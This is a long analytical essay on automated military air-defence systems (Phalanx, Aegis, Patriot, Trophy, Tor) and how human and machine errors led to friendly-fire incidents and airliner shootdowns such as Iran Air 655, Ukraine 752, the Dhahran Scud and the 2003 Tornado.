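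On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx on the American frigate *Jarrett* hit the American battleship *Missouri*. The *Missouri* was shelling Iraqi positions, and the *Jarrett* was two to three miles away. The *Missouri* launched chaff, clouds of radar-reflecting material that mislead a missile's guidance. The *Jarrett*'s Phalanx was in automatic mode and fired a short burst at the chaff. The *Missouri*'s former executive officer estimated that four rounds struck the battleship, according to the US Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*. One went through a thin bulkhead and a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

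Accounts differ on how the friendly fire came about. The Defense Department places it during an Iraqi missile attack, in which the British destroyer *Gloucester* shot down an incoming Silkworm missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the attack before dawn and the friendly fire in the afternoon, after the *Gloucester* had left. By then the crew of another British destroyer, the *Exeter*, had seen smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned that a missile was probably on its way. The second version fits the ships' movements better, and the Defense Department's account comes from a report on exposure to depleted uranium, for which the order of events that day hardly mattered. If the second version is right, people mistook smoke for a missile launch and responded with a countermeasure, which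 the automatic gun then misidentified as a missile.

The Defense Department says the gun "malfunctioned". A drifting cloud of chaff should be too slow to pass the speed test, so a fault is possible. But neither account explains what went wrong, and the gun was in a mode that allowed it to fire at whatever its computer accepted as a target. The *Missouri*'s own four Phalanxes had worked without trouble during the dawn attack. Her crew switched them from stand-by to automatic when the missile approached, and the guns did not fire.

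### The *Yugiri*: the wrong target, on an officer's order

On 4 June 1996 a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri*, west of Hawaii, so the ship's crew could practise with Phalanx. The gun shot down the A-6. Both airmen ejected, and a boat from the *Yugiri* picked them up.

Japanese officials at first suspected a fault in the gun, saying that its programming should have prevented it from firing at the aircraft. The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that the investigation that autumn instead blamed the gunnery officer, who had ordered the gun to fire before making contact with the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain, who had failed to notice the mistake.

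Whether that order could be given safely depended on the length of the tow cable. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that American officials put the target 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese official said 100 metres. The A-6 was flying at 340 knots, or 175 m/s, so with the long cable the target would have followed about 23 seconds behind it, enough time for an officer to wait until the aircraft was clear. With the short one, the gap would have been about half a second, too short for any order to fire to be safe. The longer figure is therefore more plausible for an exercise with live ammunition.

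The decision to fire was a human error, but the gun's design made the error easy to make. Phalanx could not distinguish the aircraft from the target, so the exercise relied on an officer to do so by timing the order to fire. Requiring a human order did not protect the airmen, because the officer gave it without knowing whether the gun was tracking the aircraft or the target. Newer versions have an infrared camera that lets an operator look at the target before firing.

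### Rockets, mortars and tanks

In May 2004 the US Army asked for a quick way to protect its bases in Iraq from rockets and mortars. Engineers put a Phalanx and a generator on a trailer and had tested the idea by November. The first guns went to Iraq in 2005. On land, rounds that miss can fall on people, so this version uses ammunition that destroys itself in the air.

A slower threat, such as a mortar bomb, gives people more time. Ignoring air resistance, a mortar bomb fired at 45 degrees stays in the air for √(2R/g) seconds, where R is the distance to the target and g is the acceleration due to gravity. From 4 km away that is about 29 seconds, and the bomb covers the last 1,486 metres in about nine. Even after several seconds for detection and tracking, an operator may have ten or more to check that no friendly aircraft is in the way. US crews generally kept a person in the loop to make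 this check. The radar's warning can also sound a siren, and L, the loss if the gun doesn't fire, is lower if people reach shelter. Armed forces have since used the same guns as a starting point for defence against drones.

Tanks have much less time to react than ships. An active protection system is a set of sensors and small launchers on a vehicle that destroys anti-tank rockets and missiles just before they hit. The Soviet Union fielded the first one, Drozd, in the early 1980s. In the Israeli Trophy system, radar panels cover the tank on all sides, and a computer calculates whether an incoming projectile will hit. If it will, the system fires a burst of metal pellets into its path. Trophy made its first interception in combat near Gaza in March 2011.

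A rocket-propelled grenade that averages 250 m/s takes 0.4 seconds to cover 100 metres and 0.2 seconds to cover 50. People need roughly a quarter of a second just to press a button in response to a signal they are waiting for. A person therefore cannot approve or veto the shot, and the crew controls the system only by switching it on and off.

Automatic fire at a projectile attacking a tank is easier to justify than automatic fire at aircraft, because the projectile carries nobody and hardly anything harmless flies at a tank that fast. The people most at risk are soldiers walking beside the vehicle, who can be hurt by the blast or fragments. A commander can protect them by keeping them at a distance or switching the system off, but then has to predict whether the next danger will come from a rocket or from the tank's own defences. American policy on autonomous weapons exempts many such defensive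 systems from its special review.

### The Red Sea

Late in 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began firing missiles and drones at ships in the Red Sea. American destroyers usually shot the missiles down at least eight miles away, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. On 30 January 2024 one missile came within about a mile of the destroyer *Gravely*, and the ship's Phalanx destroyed it. This was the first time in the campaign that an American ship had needed the gun.

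*US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives the speed of Houthi cruise missiles as around 1,100 km/h, or 306 m/s. If the missile was heading for the *Gravely*, it was five or six seconds from impact. At eight miles, it would have been more than 40 seconds away, and the crew could have fired an interceptor and assessed the result with the gun still in reserve.

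A senior defence official declined to tell Navy Times why USS *Gravely* had not used her longer-range weapons, which the Aegis combat system controls (*A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024). The official denied that the Houthis' attacks had become more sophisticated. If so, the likelier explanations are late detection, a missed first shot or a delay on board. The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* (2024) noted that US Central Command did not specify whether the *Gravely* had been the target.

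The interception is good evidence that Phalanx can stop a subsonic missile in combat, which the *Stark*'s gun never had the chance to do. It provides little evidence about the value of automatic mode, because the officials who described it did not say which mode the gun was in or whether anyone had approved the shot. It was also an exception, since the Navy fought most of the campaign at longer range. By January 2025 its ships had fired about 200 of their larger Standard missiles in the Red Sea, and crews usually had time to decide whether to fire them.

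## Iran Air 655 and Ukraine Airlines 752: airliners shot down by human decision

Aegis, the combat system on nearly all the US Navy's major warships, controls the Standard missiles that American destroyers fired in the Red Sea. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* fired two Standard missiles at an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Officers decided to fire, though some accounts treat the shootdown as an autonomous weapon's mistake. The officers believed a fighter was diving at their ship, while Aegis's data showed an aircraft climbing steadily.

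### Aegis and its doctrine statements

Aegis first went to sea in 1983. Watermolen (2025) explains in *The shield of the fleet* that earlier American ships had separate missile systems that shared little information. Aegis joined radar, computers and weapons into one system. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*, its radar can handle more than 100 targets at once. The computers merge the sensors' reports into one numbered track for each object.

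Doctrine statements, which are rules the crew enters in advance, largely determine what is left for the crew to do. Each one describes a kind of track by features such as speed, height, distance and IFF reply, and sets what the system does when a track fits. A captain might have the system sound an alert for any unidentified aircraft within 40 miles, and prepare a missile for anything below 500 feet that approaches at more than 600 knots. (These numbers are invented.) The Navy's specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, similarly describes doctrine as something people insert by hand to adjust and select the system's automated reactions.

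The defence analyst Paul Scharre, who visited the Navy's Aegis training centre, describes four settings for the system. In Manual, a person directs each engagement. Semi-Auto and Auto SM automate more of the preparation but leave the decision to fire to a person. In Auto-Special, the system fires by itself at any track that fits a doctrine statement, while the crew supervises and can intervene. Each statement covers one kind of track, so a crew can let the system fire automatically at sea-skimming missiles and still require approval for aircraft. This flexibility distinguishes Navy practice from the Army's use of Patriot.

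Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis, said in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat* that the system could in theory have run fully autonomously from the beginning. Calabrese said that how autonomously it runs depends on how much the crew trusts it, and that many engagements now move too fast for anyone to approve each step. Crews instead use "command by negation", the Navy's term for a veto. Lockheed Martin has an interest in customers trusting its product, but Calabrese describes the choice fairly.

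Aegis could not tell a fighter from an airliner, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed after the shootdown that the Navy had never claimed it could. A doctrine statement for aircraft therefore has to rely on indirect signs, as the crew of the *Vincennes* had to.

### The surface battle

In 1988 Iran and Iraq were still attacking ships in the Gulf. After the *Stark* disaster, the Navy had told its captains they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a shared military and civilian airport on the Strait of Hormuz, and American intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend.

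That morning an Iranian gunboat fired towards the *Vincennes*'s helicopter. Captain Will Rogers took the cruiser north at high speed, with the frigate *Elmer Montgomery*. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which produced the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). By its account the gunboats closed on the two ships, Rogers received permission to fire at 10:41, and the shooting began at 10:43. (Times here are four hours ahead of Greenwich.)

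David Evans, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 1993, disputed that the cruiser was defending itself. The helicopter's pilot had testified that he flew closer to the boats than orders allowed. The *Vincennes* crossed into Iranian waters at about 10:40, and Crowe told Congress in 1992 that the boats turned towards it at 10:42, a minute after Rogers had permission to fire. Cox (2018), director of the Navy's history office, agrees in his short history *The Fog of War* that the ship entered Iranian waters and adds that this broke standing orders.

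### Seven minutes

Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas at 10:47, 27 minutes late. Its route passed almost directly over the battle. The table combines the heights and distances recorded on the *Vincennes*'s data tapes with the crew's actions. Some times are estimates. Distances are in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km).

| Time | Distance | Height in the Aegis data | What the crew did |
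|---|---|---|---|
| 10:47 | 47 | 900 ft | An operator labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:48 | 44 | 2,500 ft | The identification supervisor looked at the airline schedule |
| 10:49 | 40 | 4,000 ft | Radio warnings began |
| 10:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | The supervisor reported a possible F-14; one of the ship's two main guns jammed |
| 10:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | Rogers announced that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
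| 10:52 | 20 | 10,000 ft | Rogers held fire and had a fire-control radar pointed at the aircraft |
| 10:53 | 15 | 11,000 ft | Reports of falling height reached Rogers soon after this |
| 10:54 | 10 | 12,950 ft | Two missiles left the launcher |
| 10:54 | 8 | 13,500 ft | The first missile hit |

The F-14 label came from an IFF reply. Military and civilian aircraft both use Mode III, but airliners do not have Mode II. Flight 655 sent a civilian Mode III code, 6760, from take-off until the missile hit it, and Aegis recorded nothing else from it. But the identification supervisor had a separate IFF display that interrogated aircraft at a chosen distance, and that distance did not update as the selected track moved. The supervisor left it set near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. A Mode II reply appeared with the code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to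 Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought the weather that day had probably carried the signal unusually far from a military aircraft on the ground.

The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over an internal voice circuit. Another crew member then typed "F-14" next to the track on the large screen in front of Captain Rogers, which made a guess from one reading look like part of the tactical picture. At 10:51 an officer who had noticed the aircraft climbing stood up and called out that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this, and nobody followed it up.

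The airline schedule did not help either, which Cox attributes partly to poor light, the late departure and confusion over time zones. Rogers also thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre of its airway, although the airway was 20 miles wide.

Cox counts seven warnings from the crew on the military distress frequency and three on the civilian one, but none on air traffic control frequencies. Some addressed an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14", so an airline captain who heard them would have had little reason to answer. The Navy later told the International Civil Aviation Organization that only one message, sent by another ship about 40 seconds before the launch, was clear enough that the pilot could not have thought it was meant for someone else. The pilot was climbing and talking to controllers, and was probably not listening to the distress frequency.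 The crew nonetheless took his silence as evidence of hostility.

### The false descent and the two track numbers

The last and worst error was made by the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the rest of the team and who reported that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed. Others agreed or repeated the report, but the airliner was climbing, at no more than 385 knots.

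One explanation is a mix-up of track numbers. The *Vincennes* first assigned the aircraft number 4474, while the frigate *Sides*, which shared data with the cruiser by radio, assigned it 4131. Aegis automatically matched the two tracks and kept 4131, without alerting anyone. The destroyer *Spruance*, outside the Gulf, then gave 4474, which was now free, to an American A-6 attack aircraft. According to Rogers, he asked at the critical moment what 4474 was doing, and somebody typed in the old number and read out the A-6's data.

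*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis based partly on interviews with Rogers, argued that the crew had confused two aircraft and that investigators had made too much of stress. Dotterway found a trace of this confusion in the investigation report. At 10:52 an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds, and the aircraft it referred to was 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Cox also accepts that the crew mixed up the two aircraft.

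The confusion accounts well for the speed of 445 or 450 knots that crew members remembered, which the airliner never reached. It is a weaker explanation for the descent, because the coordinator remembered reporting the height about once a mile from 11 miles inwards, and a five-second look at a distant aircraft could hardly have supplied those heights. Evans adds that Rogers had announced his intention to fire at 20 miles before the old number reappeared, so the confusion cannot explain that first decision, although it may have affected the final one.

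Fogarty ruled out a different fault, that two aircraft had carried the airliner's number at once. His report suggests that the coordinator may have called out distances that listeners took for heights, or may have mixed up the two on the screen. Many of the crew remembered a height of about 7,800 feet. The airliner's wreckage fell through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, so some of the crew who testified to a descent may have been remembering what happened after the launch.

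Two Navy medical specialists offered a psychological explanation they called "scenario fulfillment". Once the coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, the coordinator's mind may have discarded readings that did not fit. This is probably a better explanation of why the belief persisted than of where the particular numbers came from. The explanations are compatible, but none alone covers all the testimony.

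### Why this was not an autonomous weapon's error

The launch took several human actions. The missile system supervisor asked the anti-air warfare coordinator to confirm the order to engage, received a spoken confirmation and pressed the button that authorised firing. Rogers turned the firing key. This sequence rules out an automatic launch, although outsiders do not know which of the ship's doctrine statements were active because the Navy removed that section from the public report. Of the ship's two Phalanx guns, one was broken and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on.

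Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired on Flight 655 if he had relied only on the information from Aegis. Artificial Weapons' *AEGIS Combat System (AI)*, an anonymous web page, describes Auto-Special and then calls Flight 655 the most studied case of "autonomous weapon misidentification", which wrongly blames the system for a human error.

Even so, an automatic Aegis would not necessarily have spared the airliner. A doctrine statement covering only fast, descending aircraft would have excluded it, but one covering any unidentified aircraft that came from Bandar Abbas and ignored warnings would have caused the system to shoot it down, perhaps a minute or two sooner. Aegis measured the airliner's altitude correctly, but people would still have had to decide how altitude should affect the decision to fire.

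In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, blames the commanders' mental overload and suggests that better automation for combining data might have prevented the shootdown. This is plausible for the F-14 label, because a better system could have shown that the Mode II reply did not belong to the track. But Aegis had already combined the height data correctly, and the failure came in getting that information from the screen to the captain. Bode and Watts see the interaction between people and machine as the deciding factor, which fits the evidence better than blaming either alone.

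### How far shortage of time explains it

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought Rogers effectively had less than a minute, because he was busy with the gunboats until the aircraft came within ten miles. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

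That is too little time to send a fighter to look at the aircraft or to find the right air traffic controller, but reading the aircraft's height from a screen takes a second or two. Crist pointed out that Rogers's chief adviser on air defence had a console in front of him that would have shown the aircraft climbing. The adviser passed on the reports without looking, and later testified that he had no reason to doubt people who had been reliable before.

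Rogers had also first planned to fire at 20 miles but waited until ten, which gave him about another minute and a half. During that time the information he received got worse. Extra time helps only if somebody uses it to check the information, and the crew used most of it to repeat what they already believed, with more insistence.

The time Rogers had left also depended on which weapons he thought the aircraft carried. The F-14 is built mainly to fight other aircraft. An F-14 would have had to come within two miles to drop ordinary bombs, but with Maverick missiles it could have fired from as far as 13 miles and would already have been in range. Cox notes that American intelligence considered a modification to carry Mavericks possible but had no evidence of one.

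If Rogers had prepared only for bombs and been willing to hit the aircraft at four miles, he could have waited to fire until it was about five miles away, because an interceptor averaging 800 m/s takes about nine seconds to fly four miles. At 385 knots, the aircraft needed some 47 seconds to get from ten miles to five. To gain that time, Rogers would have had to give up a second shot and accept the risk of a missile that Iran was not known to have on its F-14s. That would have been a hard choice a year after the *Stark*, but time pressure alone did not force him to fire when he did.

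The crew's expectations seem to have mattered at least as much. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A crew could easily come to assume that any aircraft they challenged was military. But most air traffic was not challenged, and more than 1,000 airliners crossed the Gulf each week. The challenges were also poor evidence that an aircraft would attack. Ships had challenged seven F-14s in the weeks before 3 July, and investigators had no record of an Iranian F-14 ever bombing a ship.

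Under the expected-loss rule, if an attack would have killed 37 people, as on the *Stark*, and a mistake would kill 290, the crew needed to be 290/(290 + 37), or 89 per cent, certain that the aircraft was attacking before they fired. If an attack would have killed as many people as the airliner carried, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. Crowe argued that the F-14 label made little difference, because Rogers would have treated an "assumed hostile" aircraft the same way. If so, the crew had no reliable way to recognise an airliner that failed to answer, and their identification work could hardly have changed the outcome.

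The displays made the mistakes easier to make. The large screens could not show altitude, so Captain Rogers had to get it from a small readout or from other people. Rogers said he left the readouts to operators better trained to use them. Crowe recommended displaying whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The voice circuit was also overloaded, and the crew had to keep switching to another. The officer who should have coordinated air defence had not finished qualifying for the post, and Fogarty found that the petty officer reporting the descent had in effect taken the lead.

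The surface battle distracted the captain and strained the crew. After the gun jammed, the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell off the desks. Evans argues that Rogers had created much of this pressure himself by heading for the gunboats at top speed for half an hour. Fogarty and the officers who reviewed the report judged the decision to fire as it looked in the last few minutes, and found it prudent. They hardly considered whether an air defence cruiser needed to be chasing small boats under an airway.

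### The view from the *Sides*

Commander David Carlson, the captain of the *Sides*, was about 18 miles away and had much the same data as the *Vincennes*. He also took the aircraft for an F-14, because the *Vincennes* had labelled it as one, and he got no answer by radio either. He pointed a fire-control radar at it, which usually made Iranian military pilots turn back, but the aircraft kept coming.

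Carlson judged that the aircraft was no threat. He told Evans that it was climbing and slow, that it gave off no fighter radar signals, and that there was no precedent for an F-14 attacking a ship. He reached the right decision without knowing what the aircraft was, by asking whether it was behaving like an attacker. Cox writes that Carlson took it for an airliner, which goes further than Carlson's own account. Some of his crew had recognised the code of a regular flight that carried pilgrims, but the officer they say they told did not remember hearing it.

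Carlson's position was easier because the *Sides* was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft's path would not take it over the ship. He was an open critic of Rogers by the time he spoke to Evans, but the 1988 investigation had already recorded his assessment, with much the same reasons, so he did not invent it afterwards.

Carlson was astonished to hear that Rogers meant to fire, but he supposed that the crew of an Aegis cruiser must know something he did not. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force from Bahrain, approved the engagement partly out of confidence in Aegis, although he had no live data link to check the cruiser's report. This resembles automation bias, but both men were accepting the conclusion of a crew that had misread the system's output, rather than the output itself. Aegis's reputation made that conclusion harder to question.

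### TADMUS

Fogarty recommended no punishment, but called for research on stress among crews of ships with systems like Aegis. In 1990 the Navy set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme. Bode and Watts describe seven years of work that led to changes in Aegis's displays.

Part of it consisted of interviews with Aegis officers about real incidents. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues found that the officers seldom compared several options. They usually recognised a situation as a familiar kind and did what that kind called for. This is quick and often works well, but if the officers misjudge the situation at first, the wrong response follows almost directly.

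The researchers also built a prototype decision aid. It displayed the recent history of a track's height, speed and distance, and listed the evidence for and against each explanation of the aircraft's behaviour. In an experiment that Jeffrey Morrison and colleagues reported in 1996, eight experienced command teams worked through simulated encounters with the aid and a map display or with the map alone. With the aid, the officers understood the situation better, were more confident and had a lower workload.

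Eight teams are too few to measure the benefit precisely, and people in a simulator do not fear for their lives. Still, the result supports the view that display design contributed to the shootdown, since the aid showed the steady climb and the evidence against an F-14, both of which the *Vincennes*'s crew had missed. Better displays have not ended such errors. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American jet.

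### Flight 752 over Tehran

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile crew made a similar mistake with a land-based system. A few hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq, in retaliation for the killing of General Qasem Soleimani, and its air defence crews were expecting a counterattack. Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737 bound for Kyiv, left Tehran's main airport at 06:12, about an hour late. About three minutes later the crew of a Tor, a Russian-made short-range missile system, fired at it, then fired again about 30 seconds after that. All 176 people on board died.

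Iran denied responsibility for three days. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, then said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. By his account, the operator had ten seconds to decide whether to fire and tried to consult superiors, but communications had failed.

Iran's civil aviation authority said in its 2021 final report that the crew had moved the Tor and had not properly realigned it with north, which left its bearings wrong by about 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator announced the target over the communication network, but the message did not reach the coordination centre. The rules did not allow an operator to fire without reaching the centre.

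On the *Vincennes*, people passed on wrong data even though the machine's data were correct. In Tehran, the display showed the wrong direction because people had set it up incorrectly. A person in the loop offers little protection against such an error without another source of information, and the failed communications had removed the most important one.

A cruise missile at 250 m/s would cover 2.5 km in those ten seconds, so waiting could have been fatal if one had been about to strike. But the airliner was flying at little more than half that speed and threatened nobody, so much of the urgency came from the misidentification. The second missile is also hard to explain by a lack of time. The operator had about half a minute after the first launch and, according to the Iranian report, fired again because the target was still on its course.

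Canada, which had lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, set up its own forensic team. In 2021 the team reported that it had found no evidence that Iran planned the shootdown, and that the operator had probably acted without authorisation. It held senior officials mainly responsible, because command and control was poor and they had left the airspace open while expecting an attack. The team had no access to the wreckage or to Iranian witnesses, so it could test the claim that the launcher was misaligned only indirectly. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada objected that Iran's report described what had happened without properly explaining why.

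An Ontario judge went further in May 2021 and found that the missile launches were probably intentional. Iran did not defend the case, so nobody challenged the families' evidence. The finding therefore carries less weight than a contested one would.

Iranian officials had hours to close the airspace after firing their own missiles, and doing so would have protected the airliner whichever account is correct. Fogarty had made a related recommendation in 1988, urging governments to move the air routes over the Gulf and have airliners cross it above 25,000 feet.

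## Patriot from the 1991 Gulf War to the friendly-fire deaths of 2003

In Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system classified two friendly jets as enemy missiles. Patriot interceptors destroyed both jets, killing three airmen. The error began in the software, unlike the errors aboard the *Vincennes*, whose computers had measured the airliner's climb correctly, and in Tehran, where the crew had misaligned their own launcher.

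A Patriot battery has one radar, a control van and eight launchers, and a battalion headquarters usually coordinates six batteries. Engineers designed the system to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 mph (670 m/s), according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. They expected a battery to run for only a few hours in one place before moving. The Army began fielding Patriot in January 1984.

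### Two modes and an inherited logic

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode and an automatic mode. Hawley regards the semi-automatic mode as a small step beyond the Hawk, Patriot's immediate predecessor. The crew can abort an interceptor in flight.

Hawley worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the rules for automatic mode came from Safeguard, and the studies suggested that these rules were too brittle for use against aircraft. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because it already existed, and because a war with the Soviet Union might bring attacks too large for people to manage.

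Hawley's main complaint is that once automatic mode is on, operators have few points at which they can influence the computer's choices.

Patriot's targets leave its operators very different amounts of time to decide. Suppose, for illustration, that the radar detects a target at 70 km, the interceptor averages 1,200 m/s and must hit the target at least 15 km away, and the system delay is 10 seconds. A ballistic missile at 2,000 m/s then leaves five seconds to decide, while an aircraft at 250 m/s leaves more than three minutes. A mode that suits the missile is therefore poorly suited to the aircraft. GAO notes that operators could instruct the computer to intercept only certain types of target, but this protects aircraft only if the computer classifies them correctly.

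### Scuds make automatic fire normal

From 1988, upgrades gave Patriot a limited ability to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired missiles of this type, called Scuds, at Saudi Arabia and Israel, and Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to engage them. Hawley accepts that this was necessary because the process was too complex and fast for a person to take part in each step. He also mentions anecdotal reports that automatic mode nearly caused friendly fire during the war.

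The Army left the Gulf War confident in Patriot, based on evidence that was soon disputed. President George H. W. Bush told the manufacturer's employees that Patriot had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that a congressional investigation in 1992 put the number at no more than four of 47.

By Hawley's account, the Army then came to rely on automatic mode while giving crews less training and staffing them with less experienced people. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning that operators who only supervise a machine tend to trust it too much and notice its errors too late. He urged the people who developed the system and its training to be cautious, but did not persuade them.

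### Dhahran: a clock error and a missed Scud

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit protecting the nearby air base, never fired at it. The battery had been running for over 100 hours, and an error that grew with running time had caused its radar to search the wrong place.

When Patriot's radar detected an object that might be a Scud, the computer predicted where the object should appear next. It then processed only the echoes from a small window, called the range gate, around that point. If an object appeared inside the window, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and kept tracking it. If nothing appeared there, the computer had no target to engage.

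The prediction depended on the object's speed and the time since the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, much as one third does in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. The stored value was too small by about one part in a million (more exactly, 2⁻²⁰). After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error was:

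360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO calculated how far this displaced the range gate:

| Hours of continuous running | Error in the calculated time | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 s | 330 m |
| 72 | 0.2472 s | 494 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

The distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 m/s. GAO's text gives 3,750 mph, or 1,676 m/s, which would make the shift after 100 hours about 575 metres. The battery would have missed the Scud at either speed. Army officials said that Patriot lost its target once the gate had shifted by half its width, which happened after about 20 hours. That implies a gate about 275 metres wide, so after 100 hours it was two and a half widths from its correct position.

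But the computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the clock error alone should have been harmless. The prediction uses the time between two radar pulses. If the two pulse times carry nearly the same error, subtracting one from the other removes almost all of it. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would shift the gate by about two millimetres.

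Skeel found that an earlier improvement had caused the trouble. To cope with fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a routine that converted the clock's time more accurately, but they did not insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places where the program needed it. The computer therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the whole accumulated error remained.

The Army had known about the problem for two weeks. Israeli crews used data recorders on their Patriots, but American commanders avoided the recorders for fear of causing a shutdown. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift in the gate after eight hours. The office released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could displace the gate, but did not say how long that was. Officials assumed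 that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. Restarting it every eight hours would have put the battery out of action for about 0.3 per cent of the time. The project office already had the data to work out a safe limit on running time, because a 20 per cent shift after eight hours means a 50 per cent shift after 20 hours.

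*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, uses Dhahran to argue that the decisive failures can lie between the people who write software and the people who use it. The engineers understood the fault but did not know how crews were using the system, and the crews did not know that a restart mattered.

Alpha Battery's computer had no confirmed target to show its operators, so keeping a person in or on the loop would not have helped. A person in that role can only approve or veto shots the computer has recommended, which guards against firing by mistake but does little to prevent a failure to fire.

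### The Tornado

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reports that up to 40 American Patriot units and 22 from four allied countries took part in the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Their task was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

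At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The second of a pair, it had just begun its descent when a Patriot interceptor hit it at 17,938 feet, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams instantly.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no answer, and launched in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

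The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many models from around the world, and a descending Tornado matched them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

A correct IFF reply would have prevented the misclassification. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's IFF before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The airmen had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft without working IFF.

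The battery could query aircraft in the encrypted Mode 4, but its crew had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft also used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. Loading them might have made no difference to this aircraft, since a power failure could have disabled both modes.

The crew also had little outside information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. The Tornado was following the published speed and height for its return, but the people who wrote those procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were.

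Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds but doesn't explain the figure. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction. That includes the interceptor's flight, so it is compatible with the Ministry's figure. The board had statements from British and American witnesses and exchanged information with the Army's investigators, so its one-minute figure is probably the most reliable.

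If the crew had a minute, they could have waited, and the board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed. But Patriot crews trained to react quickly and engage early, and had little practice in recognising false alarms.

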